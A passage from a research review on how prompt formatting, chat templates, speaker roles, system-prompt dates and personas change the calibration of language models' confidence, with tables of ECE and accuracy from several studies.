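|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | One order | 67.6% | 49.4% | 18.2 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Average of four | 57.9% | 54.7% | 3.2 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | One order | 91.4% | 67.4% | 24.0 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Average of four | 79.7% | 71.3% | 8.4 | 0.80 |

Averaging cut ECE by about 15 points in both models. In each row, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so the improvement is the drop in mean confidence plus the gain in accuracy. Lower confidence accounts for 9.7 of the 15.0 points for the smaller model and 11.7 of the 15.6 for the larger one, and higher accuracy accounts for the rest.

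Averaging across orders works because a preference for one position favours a different option in each order. In one example, a version of Qwen3 0.6B with weights rounded to four bits had to choose the most useful items for a power failure. It chose option A in all four orders, whatever A contained. After averaging, the correct answer, flashlights and batteries, had the highest probability at 0.38, against 0.24 for the next option. Averaging also lowers the model's confidence when its answers differ across orders, which shows uncertainty that can't be seen from a single order.

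The single-order ECEs are not directly comparable with those in *Mind the Gap*. Khan and colleagues used different models and questions, and they handled the space in a third way, ending the prompt at the colon and scoring the letters without a leading space, as in "Answer:D".

Stated confidence needs an additional control because models often write their answers with some random sampling, and a researcher could mistake the resulting variation for an effect of option order. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) asked each question in four option orders, with five samples per order, and subtracted the variation expected from sampling alone.

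### The character between solved examples

The largest effects in this area come from studies that measured only accuracy. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as separators between the solved examples in a prompt. On MMLU, accuracy differed between the best and worst character by 18.3 points for the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for that of Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for that of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

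These ranges describe extremes, and two characters chosen at random would usually differ much less. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its score with the question mark was more than four standard deviations below the mean. Naming the character in the instructions raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by 14.2 points.

The effect of a fall in accuracy on calibration depends on how confidence changes. If an overconfident model loses 20 points of accuracy and its confidence stays the same, ECE rises by 20 points, but if its confidence falls by the same amount, ECE may hardly change.

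The measured effect of format also depends on how the evaluator extracts answers. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied separators, spacing, capital letters and label styles on 52 tasks. They scored answers either by matching the text the model wrote or by choosing the option with the highest probability. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats averaged about 16 points with text matching and 1.5 with option probabilities. Much of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from how the model wrote its answer. Studies of token confidence usually compare option probabilities, so large accuracy ranges based on written answers are a poor guide to how much format would change their ECE.

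More capable models can still be sensitive to format. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 differed by 8 to 10 points between formats on some tasks in the same study.

### JSON, Markdown and plain text

Software often needs prompts or answers in a structured format such as JSON. Two studies compared prompt formats but did not measure calibration. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested the same prompts in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. On MMLU, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a version of GPT-4 scored highest with Markdown (81.2%) and lowest with JSON (73.9%). *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared Markdown and plain-text prompts on five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and found that neither format reliably led to better instruction following.

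Requiring a structured answer can also lower accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX output on science, mathematics and logic questions. When they only requested a format, accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 to 6.6 points for six open-weight models. Accuracy rose slightly for three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

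Many individual answers changed in ways that the averages don't show. Of the questions that the open-weight models answered correctly in free text, they answered about 24% incorrectly in a structured format, which means that many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Lee and colleagues did not report how confident the models were in these answers.

Some software goes further and enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, set out what this does to the probabilities. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$, an allowed answer $Y$ of $T$ tokens has the new probability

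$$P_C(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

$Z_t$ can't exceed 1, so blocking tokens never lowers the probability of an allowed answer and usually raises it. For a single answer letter, blocking is the same as dividing the letter's probability by the total for all four letters. For longer answers, the values of $Z_t$ can differ from one answer to another, so blocking may also change their ranking.

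Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy and how often software could read the output. When the prompt and required format stayed the same, accuracy with token blocking was equal or higher. Lee and colleagues found a small additional loss from blocking, averaging 1.6 points, but both groups attribute most of the loss to differences in the prompt and requested format.

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, measured calibration on text classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a message or the intent of a bank customer. The table gives averages over nine aligned models and five datasets, with token confidence calculated the same way throughout.

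| Output | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, full category names | 72.3% | 22.3 | 0.76 |
| JSON, full category names | 71.5% | 22.2 | 0.76 |
| Plain text, short codes | 66.7% | 25.6 | 0.76 |
| JSON, short codes | 68.3% | 24.7 | 0.77 |

JSON made little difference to average calibration. Replacing the category names with single-token codes, such as letters, raised ECE by 2.5 to 3.3 points. Accuracy fell by at least as much, so the rise in ECE probably reflects worse answers rather than greater confidence. AUROC barely changed.

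The effect of JSON also depends on how the evaluator scores category names that are several tokens long. When Cook and Song divided each name's log-probability by its number of tokens, ECE was 24.9 points with JSON and 21.3 with plain text. Accuracy was 4.2 points lower with JSON, so worse answers could again explain the higher ECE. Cook and Song used only one prompt for each method and dataset, so we don't know how much other wordings would change these results.

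In a separate test, the models wrote their confidence as a field in the JSON output. Moving this field from before the category to after it lowered ECE only from 21.7 to 21.2 points but raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.66. Replacing percentages with five phrases, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", lowered ECE to 15.0 points and AUROC to 0.64. Cook and Song counted any confidence value the software could not read as 100%, so a format that causes more reading errors can raise ECE even if the model's judgement has not changed.

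## What do the chat template and the speaker roles change?

In the main controlled study of chat templates and speaker roles, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that putting an aligned model's input into its chat template raised the ECE of token confidence by an average of 2.7 points. Speaker role had a larger effect. When they asked a model how confident it was in a proposed answer, ECE was 9.8 to 26.1 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's.

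### Separating alignment from the template

Comparing a base model in plain text with an aligned model in a chat template changes both the training and the format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore also tested the aligned model in plain text. The difference between the two models in plain text shows the effect of alignment, and the difference between the aligned model's results with and without its template shows the effect of the template.

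They tested the three conditions on MMLU with a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and measured confidence from the token probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy: base, plain | Accuracy: aligned, plain | Accuracy: aligned, template | ECE: base, plain | ECE: aligned, plain | ECE: aligned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.81% | 68.77% | 69.12% | 6.64 | 11.76 | 16.66 |
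| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.04% | 78.60% | 79.30% | 5.72 | 7.96 | 10.87 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.72% | 69.82% | 72.98% | 4.25 | 23.95 | 24.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.40% | 82.11% | 83.16% | 3.97 | 11.34 | 13.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.47% | 56.95% | 58.14% | 6.19 | 38.35 | 42.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.98% | 74.39% | 74.49% | 10.28 | 22.26 | 24.53 |

Alignment added 13.1 points of ECE on average, and the template added another 2.7. The effect of alignment ranged from 2.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32.2 for Gemma 3 4B, with a median of 9.7. The template added between 0.2 and 4.9 points.

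Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that alignment is the main source of miscalibration and that the template aggravates it. This conclusion fits the Qwen and Gemma models well, but not the Llama models. For Llama 3.1 8B, alignment added 5.1 points and the template added 4.9. For the 70B model, the template added slightly more than alignment did. Alignment doesn't always raise ECE, and in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), it lowered ECE in three of eight pairs of base and aligned models.

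Accuracy rose at both steps for all six models, so worse answers cannot explain the higher error. The models' confidence rose more than their accuracy. The average Brier score also got worse, rising from 0.153 for the base models to 0.217 for the aligned models in plain text and 0.232 in the template.

Besides adding special tokens, the template arm words the first line differently and puts "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn. Kim and Kang found an average change of 3.1 points when they moved this marker, so its position alone could have as large an effect as the whole template had here.

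### How precise are these figures?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not give the number of questions, but they probably used 285, which would be five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the table match a whole number of correct answers out of 285. For example, 179 correct answers give 62.81%. If the sample size were unrelated to 285, only about one accuracy in 35 would match.

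With 285 questions, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The template's gain in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B is a single question. The study reports no significance tests for this experiment, and the smaller changes in ECE, such as the 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B, could easily be due to chance. ECE rose in all six models, which is better evidence than any one of the increases, but the models presumably answered the same questions, so the six results are not fully independent.

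It is also unclear which probabilities the ECE covers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they used all four options, but their Brier scores for the aligned Gemma 3 4B are too high for that. When a Brier score is averaged over four options, a question scores at most 0.5 if the model puts all its confidence on one wrong option, and at most 0.25 if the model answers correctly. With 57% accuracy, the overall score therefore can't exceed about 0.36. The published scores are 0.38 in plain text and 0.42 in the template, which are possible if the calculation covers only the chosen option.

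If the same is true of the other models, chance has a large effect on the base models' figures. When ECE is calculated from only the chosen options on 285 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of about four or five points, close to the figures for most of the base models. Chance could not produce the 20 or 30 points that alignment added to the ECE of the two 4B models.

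### The missing arm

The experiment did not test base models in a chat template, so it cannot show whether the template harms calibration in general or only in aligned models. It also leaves the effect of alignment within the template unknown. Average ECE was 6.2 points for base models in plain text and 22.0 for aligned models in their template. If, for example, base models had reached 12 points in a template, the effect of alignment would be 10 points there, compared with 13.1 in plain text, and the template would have harmed base models more than aligned ones.

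Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, come close to supplying the missing comparison. They had an aligned model answer, passed the same input and answer through its base model, and used the base model's token probabilities as the confidence. On MMLU, this lowered ECE from 10.7 to 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 25.7 to 3.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 24.7 to 4.7 for Olmo 2 7B. But the description of the method doesn't make clear whether the input included a chat template. If it didn't, the result doesn't show how base models react to chat tokens.

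### The template's effect when researchers ask for confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the three arms with P(True) and with stated confidence, given as a percentage or as one of seven phrases. They proposed each of the four options in turn and asked how confident the model was in it. For stated confidence, they calculated the probability of every permitted reply, corrected for the bias toward short labels, and took the most likely reply instead of letting the model write freely.

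In this test, one in four proposed answers is correct, so a model that was certain that every option was correct would have an ECE of 75 points. These figures are therefore not comparable with those for token confidence.

Alignment again raised ECE, in all 18 combinations of model and method. The average increase in plain text was 17.6 points for P(True), 15.6 for percentages and 11.3 for phrases. The template's effect was less consistent. The table shows how much ECE changed when the aligned model was given its template instead of plain text, with the proposed answer in the assistant's turn.

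| Model | Token confidence | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.9 | −4.7 | −13.6 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +2.9 | +3.9 | +20.0 | +13.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.2 | −1.3 | +6.9 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +2.4 | −4.1 | +9.2 | +11.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.8 | +7.7 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.3 | +7.8 | +13.1 | −7.0 |
| Average | +2.7 | +1.6 | +5.9 | +4.8 |

Under P(True), the template lowered ECE in three of the six models. Results from Llama 3.1 8B alone would suggest that the template greatly improves calibration with percentages but worsens it with phrases. All the averages show higher error with the template, but for P(True) the average increase is small compared with the differences between models.

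### The same answer in the assistant's or the user's turn

The second experiment kept the aligned model and its template and changed who gave the answer. In one prompt, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn contains a proposed answer, and the user then asks for the model's confidence in it. In the other, the user gives both the question and the answer, then asks for the model's confidence. The researchers again proposed all four options, so the answer in the assistant's turn might not be the one the model would have chosen.

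ECE was higher for every model and method when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 9.8 points for P(True), 17.9 for percentages and 26.1 for phrases. The differences ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B with P(True) to 43.6 for Qwen3 30B with phrases, and 15 of the 18 were statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE changed by only 2.0 and 2.5 points with the two forms of stated confidence.

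Average confidence was also higher in the assistant's turn, by 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 points for the three methods. For Qwen3 4B with P(True), confidence was 16.4 points higher in the assistant's turn, but ECE was almost the same. This can happen if the model is underconfident with one prompt and overconfident with the other.

The next table gives the average ECE over the six models for every arm.

| Model and format | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
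|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 9.6 | 39.3 | 34.0 |
| Aligned, plain text | 27.2 | 54.9 | 45.3 |
| Aligned, template, answer in assistant's turn | 28.8 | 60.8 | 50.1 |
| Aligned, template, answer in user's turn | 19.0 | 42.9 | 24.0 |

When the answer was in the user's turn, the aligned models had lower average error with the chat template than in plain text. The template's effect on this kind of confidence therefore depends on where the evaluator puts the answer.

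The confidence values were also inconsistent with one another. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. With the answers in the assistant's turn, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% across the three methods. Putting the answers in the user's turn lowered the range to 135% to 243%.

To check that the effect did not depend on a list of answer options, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a version of MMLU without options. The table shows how much higher average ECE was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

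| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 9.8 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| MMLU, no options | 6.3 | 14.8 | 18.1 |
| GSM8K | 14.2 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 7.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The differences between models were again large. On GSM8K, the role changed the ECE of Qwen3 30B by at most 1.1 points and that of Llama 3.1 70B by 9.1 to 24.8 points. But on the original MMLU test with stated confidence, Qwen3 30B had some of the largest changes and Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest. Neither model was consistently more sensitive to roles than the other in these tests.

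GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed the same pattern on MMLU. Its ECE was higher in the assistant's turn by 7.7 points for P(True), 8.7 for percentages and 11.3 for phrases.

### Ownership bias and other explanations

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an "ownership bias". On their account, the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency of aligned models to agree with users. If sycophancy dominated, models should be more confident in an answer that comes from the user, but they are more confident in their own. However, the user in these prompts only supplies an answer and asks about it, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the user argued for it.

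The two prompts differ in wording as well as speaker. In the stated-confidence versions, the request refers to "your answer" when the answer is in the assistant's turn and to "the answer" when it is in the user's. The opening line also changes, from a command to answer the question to a description of a question with its answer. Some of the difference in results could come from this wording. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers 7.1 points more often on average when the prompt credited them with a counterargument than when the same argument had no stated author.

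It is also possible that the user's turn lowers confidence more than the assistant's turn raises it. Users often show a model an answer to have it checked, and a model could learn from such conversations to doubt what they submit. The plain-text arm, which has no speakers, gives a rough comparison. For all three methods, its average ECE is closer to that of the assistant's turn than to that of the user's turn. For phrases, moving from plain text to the assistant's turn adds 4.8 points, while moving to the user's turn removes 21.3. These results fit doubt about users' answers at least as well as a bias toward the model's own.

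Stated confidence may also partly measure how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for their confidence and later let them choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13 for confidence on a ten-step verbal scale. When an answer is in the assistant's turn, the model has already given it, which might raise its stated confidence for the same reason. Kumaran did not vary the speaker, so this link is untested, and it would not directly explain the effect on P(True).

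An earlier experiment gives more support to the idea of ownership. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, with the model's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and in many cases with advice from a fictitious second model. Showing the model its first answer raised its token confidence in that answer by 21 points. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

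On an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer, so it was not simply copying the visible answer. On the latitude task, the model's tendency to keep the visible answer disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This control measured changes of answer, not confidence, but it suggests that stated authorship can matter.

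Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that placing work in the assistant's turn affected a model's ratings of it far more than stating who had written it, although the effect was weaker and less consistent in question answering. In a related result, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from an outside source.

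These studies make it likely that the effect is real, but they do not show what causes it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published their experiment in July 2026, and no independent group appears to have repeated it yet. A clearer test would use the same wording in both turns and separately vary who the prompt names as the author.

### Moving the answer as a remedy

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose using the effect to get better confidence estimates. The model first answers the question as usual. The software then presents the question and answer in a user turn and asks for the model's confidence. This requires a second request, but no retraining or access to the model's weights.

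In nine of the 18 combinations of model and method, the aligned model had a lower ECE in the user's turn than its base version had in plain text. Five of these combinations used phrases. With P(True), the two Llama models had a slightly lower ECE than their base versions, but Gemma 3 4B still had an ECE of 40.3 points, compared with 2.1 for its base version.

The multiple-choice test may overstate how well the remedy works in practice. Only 25% of the proposed answers are correct, and the models were far too confident on average, so almost anything that lowers confidence will lower ECE. A user would normally ask only about the answer the model chose. Those answers were right 58% to 83% of the time in the template, so the same reduction in confidence could make some models underconfident. The tests without options are closer to normal use because the model judges a single answer, and ECE fell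 in those tests too.

Lower confidence is also of limited use if it does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Giving every option 25% confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.188. With the answers in the user's turn, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only phrases did better than a constant 25%, and only slightly.

The study gives no AUROC, but its plots of individual answers offer some evidence that the ranking improved. One group of wrong answers received confidence close to zero in the user's turn but up to 60% in the assistant's. Elsewhere in the plots, right and wrong answers mostly overlapped. Moving an answer to the user's turn also cannot remove a preference that does not depend on roles, since a model may favor its own wrong answer even when nothing in the prompt shows who wrote it.

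## Do the system prompt and its hidden contents matter?

Changing an irrelevant detail in the system prompt, such as the date, usually shifts ECE by less than a point. A persona or an instruction about confidence can shift it by much more, in some tests by close to 20 points.

### How the date gets into the prompt

The default chat templates of Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models insert the current date above whatever system prompt the evaluator writes. Companies that host models can also add the date on their own servers.

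In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) showed this with Qwen3, whose default template contains no date. They asked it for the date through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access. The model gave the current date, so the host must have supplied it.

### Nine models on every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine aligned models a system prompt that contained only the current date, then changed the date from January 1 to December 31, 2024, and kept everything else the same. They began the assistant's turn with "Answer:" and read the token confidence of each answer letter, so random sampling did not affect the results. The questions came from MMLU, ARC Challenge and GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. A language model screened them and found none whose answer depended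 on the date.

The table shows the gap in ECE between each model's best and worst dates. The second column gives each model's ECE on MMLU with no date in the prompt.

| Model | ECE on MMLU, no date | Range on MMLU | Range on GPQA | Range on ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 | 2.38 | 4.17 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.2 | 3.35 | 4.61 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4 | 2.05 | 2.98 | 1.78 |
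| Gemma 3 27B | 24.2 | 1.49 | 3.23 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.3 | 2.41 | 2.93 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.0 | 2.47 | 3.39 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4 14B | 15.4 | 1.61 | 3.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9.2 | 3.68 | 5.16 | 2.87 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.2 | 3.55 | 6.15 | 2.42 |

The average range is 2.7 points. The largest, 6.15 points, comes from GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA, where the model's accuracy was close to chance. Without a date, it answered 32.3% of those questions correctly and had an ECE of 54.0 points.

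On MMLU, four models have ECEs between 14.2 and 15.4 points, so their order could depend on the date of the test. The difference between Gemma 3 4B and the others is too large for a change of date to eliminate.

Most of the variation in ECE probably comes from changes in the models' answers rather than in their confidence. The accuracy ranges average 2.5 points, almost the same as the ECE ranges. We would expect this if these overconfident models kept the same confidence and only their accuracy changed.

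No date consistently gave higher accuracy. When the researchers compared the same model on two datasets, or two models on the same dataset, a date moved both accuracies in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Accuracy drifted over the year for a few combinations of model and dataset. Correlations between date and accuracy ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, with a median of 0.02. Prompts without a date gave results within the range for dated prompts. The date therefore adds noise to a calibration figure without shifting it in a predictable direction.

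### A check on GPT-5.1

On seven consecutive days in December 2025, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a closed model whose provider adds the date. They left the system prompt empty, turned reasoning off and set the temperature to zero, which minimises random sampling. Accuracy varied most on GPQA, by up to 4 points. They did not report calibration for this test.

Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences between days. But the researchers could not set the date themselves, and another change on the provider's servers between days could have had the same effect.

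### The typical change is much smaller than the range

The standard deviation gives a better idea of the typical change than the range over a whole year, which depends on the two most extreme days. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, *Dating the Model* reports that ECE has a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 2.56% across dates. With an ECE of about 14.5 points, that is a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

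The range for the same model and test is 2.38 points, more than six times as large. Chance would produce roughly this range, because if daily results follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 365 typically differ by about six standard deviations, or 2.2 points here. With only five dates, the expected range would be about 0.9 points, even though each date had just as much effect. Two days picked at random would differ by about 0.4 points on average.

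The researchers tested other sources of variation with far fewer settings, so the coefficient of variation allows a fairer comparison. The last column gives each figure in points, using the same ECE of 14.5.

| What changed | Settings | Coefficient of variation of ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 3.54% | 0.5 points |
| Order of the options | 5 | 3.12% | 0.5 points |
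| Date | every day of 2024 | 2.56% | 0.4 points |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 2.54% | 0.4 points |
| Batch size | 8 | 2.00% | 0.3 points |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 1.60% | 0.2 points |

Numerical precision, batch size (the number of inputs processed together) and hardware matter because they change how the computer rounds numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date has a larger effect than any of these three. That holds for accuracy, but for ECE the date and numerical precision are practically tied. Three settings are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

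The six system prompts included an empty one, the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", and two that described the model as an expert or as highly intelligent. Varying the prompt changed ECE slightly more than varying the date did, and changed accuracy by the same amount. The model therefore seems sensitive to small changes in the system prompt, not just to dates. Changing the user's location had about as large an effect, although the researchers found no provider that adds the location.

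### How many questions did the test use?

The study's appendix lists 14,042 MMLU questions, but the results suggest a sample of 285, which is probably also the number used in the chat-template experiment. The paper gives 18 accuracy ranges for MMLU, nine without solved examples and nine with five. Sixteen of the 18 ranges equal a whole number of questions out of 285, far more than chance would produce.

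The mathematics results show a similar pattern. Eight of the nine GSM8K accuracy ranges fit a sample of 132 questions, although the appendix lists 1,319. But the MMLU accuracies without a date fit a sample of 285 questions no better than chance, so the sample size is uncertain.

This kind of noise averages out in larger tests. If the date affects each question independently, going from 285 questions to 14,042 would make the variation about seven times smaller, reducing the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 0.4 points to about 0.05. The lack of any pattern across datasets makes independence plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on the full set.

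The study reports larger effects for written answers, which need similar caution. On GSM8K, accuracy differed by an average of 7.75 points between the best and worst dates. The models wrote these answers using their default random sampling and a fixed seed, the number that determines the random choices. A new date can change the sampled text even with the same seed, so part of this range may be sampling noise.

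### Which answers change with the date

In all nine models, confidence was lower on the MMLU questions where changing the date changed the model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, mean confidence was 42% on these questions and 84% on the others. When the chosen option has a probability of 42%, another option can be almost as likely, so a small change in the scores can change the answer.

Gemma 3 4B changed answers even when it was very confident. Its mean confidence was 89% on the questions whose answers changed, compared with 99% on the rest. This may be because its probabilities are very sharp. If two options have scores of 4 and 2 and the others are negligible, the first has a probability of 88%. If the scores swap, the model is just as confident in the other answer.

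A confidence threshold that catches unstable answers in one model may therefore miss them in another. A 60% threshold, for example, would probably catch many of Llama's unstable answers but few of Gemma's.

### Personas that favour an answer

The expert descriptions in the six system prompts had little effect, but a persona can matter much more when it makes one answer more likely. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical language models with a one-sentence system prompt such as "You are a [role]." The models decided whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. They calculated ECE from the token probabilities of these three options.

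For 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or a brief stroke-like attack, prompts assigning the role of emergency physician or emergency nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 points and lowered ECE by a similar amount. For 201 routine cases, the same roles often lowered accuracy by around 10 points and worsened calibration. These effects largely cancelled out when the researchers combined the groups, so neither would have been visible in an overall ECE.

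A bias toward one answer could explain this reversal. The medical roles increased the share of patients the models sent to emergency care by up to 21 percentage points. This produces more correct answers if most of the patients need emergency care and fewer if most do not. If this explanation is right, the better calibration in the emergency group came mainly from more correct answers and does not show that the persona made the model better at judging its own uncertainty.

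Other studies asked models to state their confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o ten questions at a time and asked how many they expected to be answered correctly. The estimates were higher for an expert than for a layman, while accuracy stayed about the same. However, the models answered the questions in the role of an expert or layman, whereas the confidence prompt asked how many questions another person, "A", could answer. It is reasonable to expect an expert to do better, so this result is weak evidence of the models' confidence in their own answers.

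The same study tested demographic personas more directly, because the confidence prompt asked how many questions "you" can answer. Llama and Claude underestimated their accuracy for every combination of race, gender and age group, and did so more with female personas than with male ones. GPT-4o's estimates varied little. Accuracy again changed little, so the personas mainly affected stated confidence.

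Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, instructed five models to adopt high or low levels of five personality traits. The models rated how relevant documents were to a search and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. The study measured overconfidence in wrong answers and underconfidence in right ones separately, rather than using ECE, which revealed a trade-off. High neuroticism reduced overconfidence but also made models less confident when they were right. High conscientiousness kept confidence high in right answers but didn't lower it enough in wrong ones. Low conscientiousness gave the best balance.

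### Instructions to be cautious

Asking for caution has little effect unless the prompt also tells the model to report lower numbers. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompts that asked for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table shows how four of them changed GPT-3.5's mean stated confidence on seven datasets, relative to the neutral prompt.

| Prompt | Average change | Smallest to largest value |
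|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | −19.7 points | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | −0.8 points | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | −1.1 points | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Very confident | +1.9 points | −0.7 to +5.4 |

The "cautious" prompt tells the model that it is making important decisions and should avoid high confidence in wrong answers. The "very cautious" prompt adds an instruction to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers", and that instruction accounts for nearly all of the drop. The "confident" prompt slightly lowered confidence on all seven datasets, perhaps because it also mentions important decisions.

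Such a drop improves calibration only if the model was overconfident enough beforehand, as GPT-3.5 was with the neutral prompt. On an object-counting test, it gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only about half the time. The very cautious prompt lowered ECE by 16 points and raised AUROC by 0.29, assuming the paper's percentages are differences in points here, as they are elsewhere in it. The rise in AUROC means that the instruction did more than lower every confidence score equally. With the neutral prompt, almost every answer had the same confidence, so the scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With the cautious prompt, answers at 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time and those at 10% about 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues present this test as an illustration, and their main results combine all five prompts, so those results do not show how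 well the cautious prompt works alone on other tasks.

A general warning about overconfidence did not help in a larger comparison of forecasting prompts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 questions about future events, with a preregistered analysis plan. The instruction "Be cautious of overconfidence", followed by a request to consider uncertainties, changed the Brier score by 0.000. It did not make the forecasts more cautious either, as they were 13.7 points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 for the control prompt.

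A persona based on highly accurate human forecasters moved the forecasts to an average of 17.1 percentage points from 50%, but improved the Brier score by only 0.001, well within chance. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning (updating a starting probability as evidence comes in) moved the forecasts even farther from 50%, to an average of 19.9 points, and worsened the Brier score by 0.030.

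## Can the format decide whether stated or token confidence looks better?

The format can decide which looks better. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token confidence. In eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE.

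### One answer in three scoring contexts

Kim and Kang tested five aligned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions: TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects. The models wrote short answers without seeing any answer options. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set has 734 to 1,155 answers.

Kim and Kang used a single prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) to get both the answer and its stated confidence. They then measured the token confidence of the same answer in three contexts, using the geometric mean over its tokens. The table shows these contexts for an example question whose answer is "Mercury".

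| Context | User's turn | Start of the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Question: Which planet has the shortest year? Answer: | Mercury |
| "Answer:" | Question: Which planet has the shortest year? | Answer: Mercury |
| "Guess:" | Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct [...] The question is: Which planet has the shortest year? | Guess: Mercury |

The model wrote its answer in the "Guess:" context. In the other two contexts, the evaluator inserts that answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it.

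### How the comparison changed

The next table gives averages over the 20 combinations. Stated confidence has the same scores throughout because it never changes.

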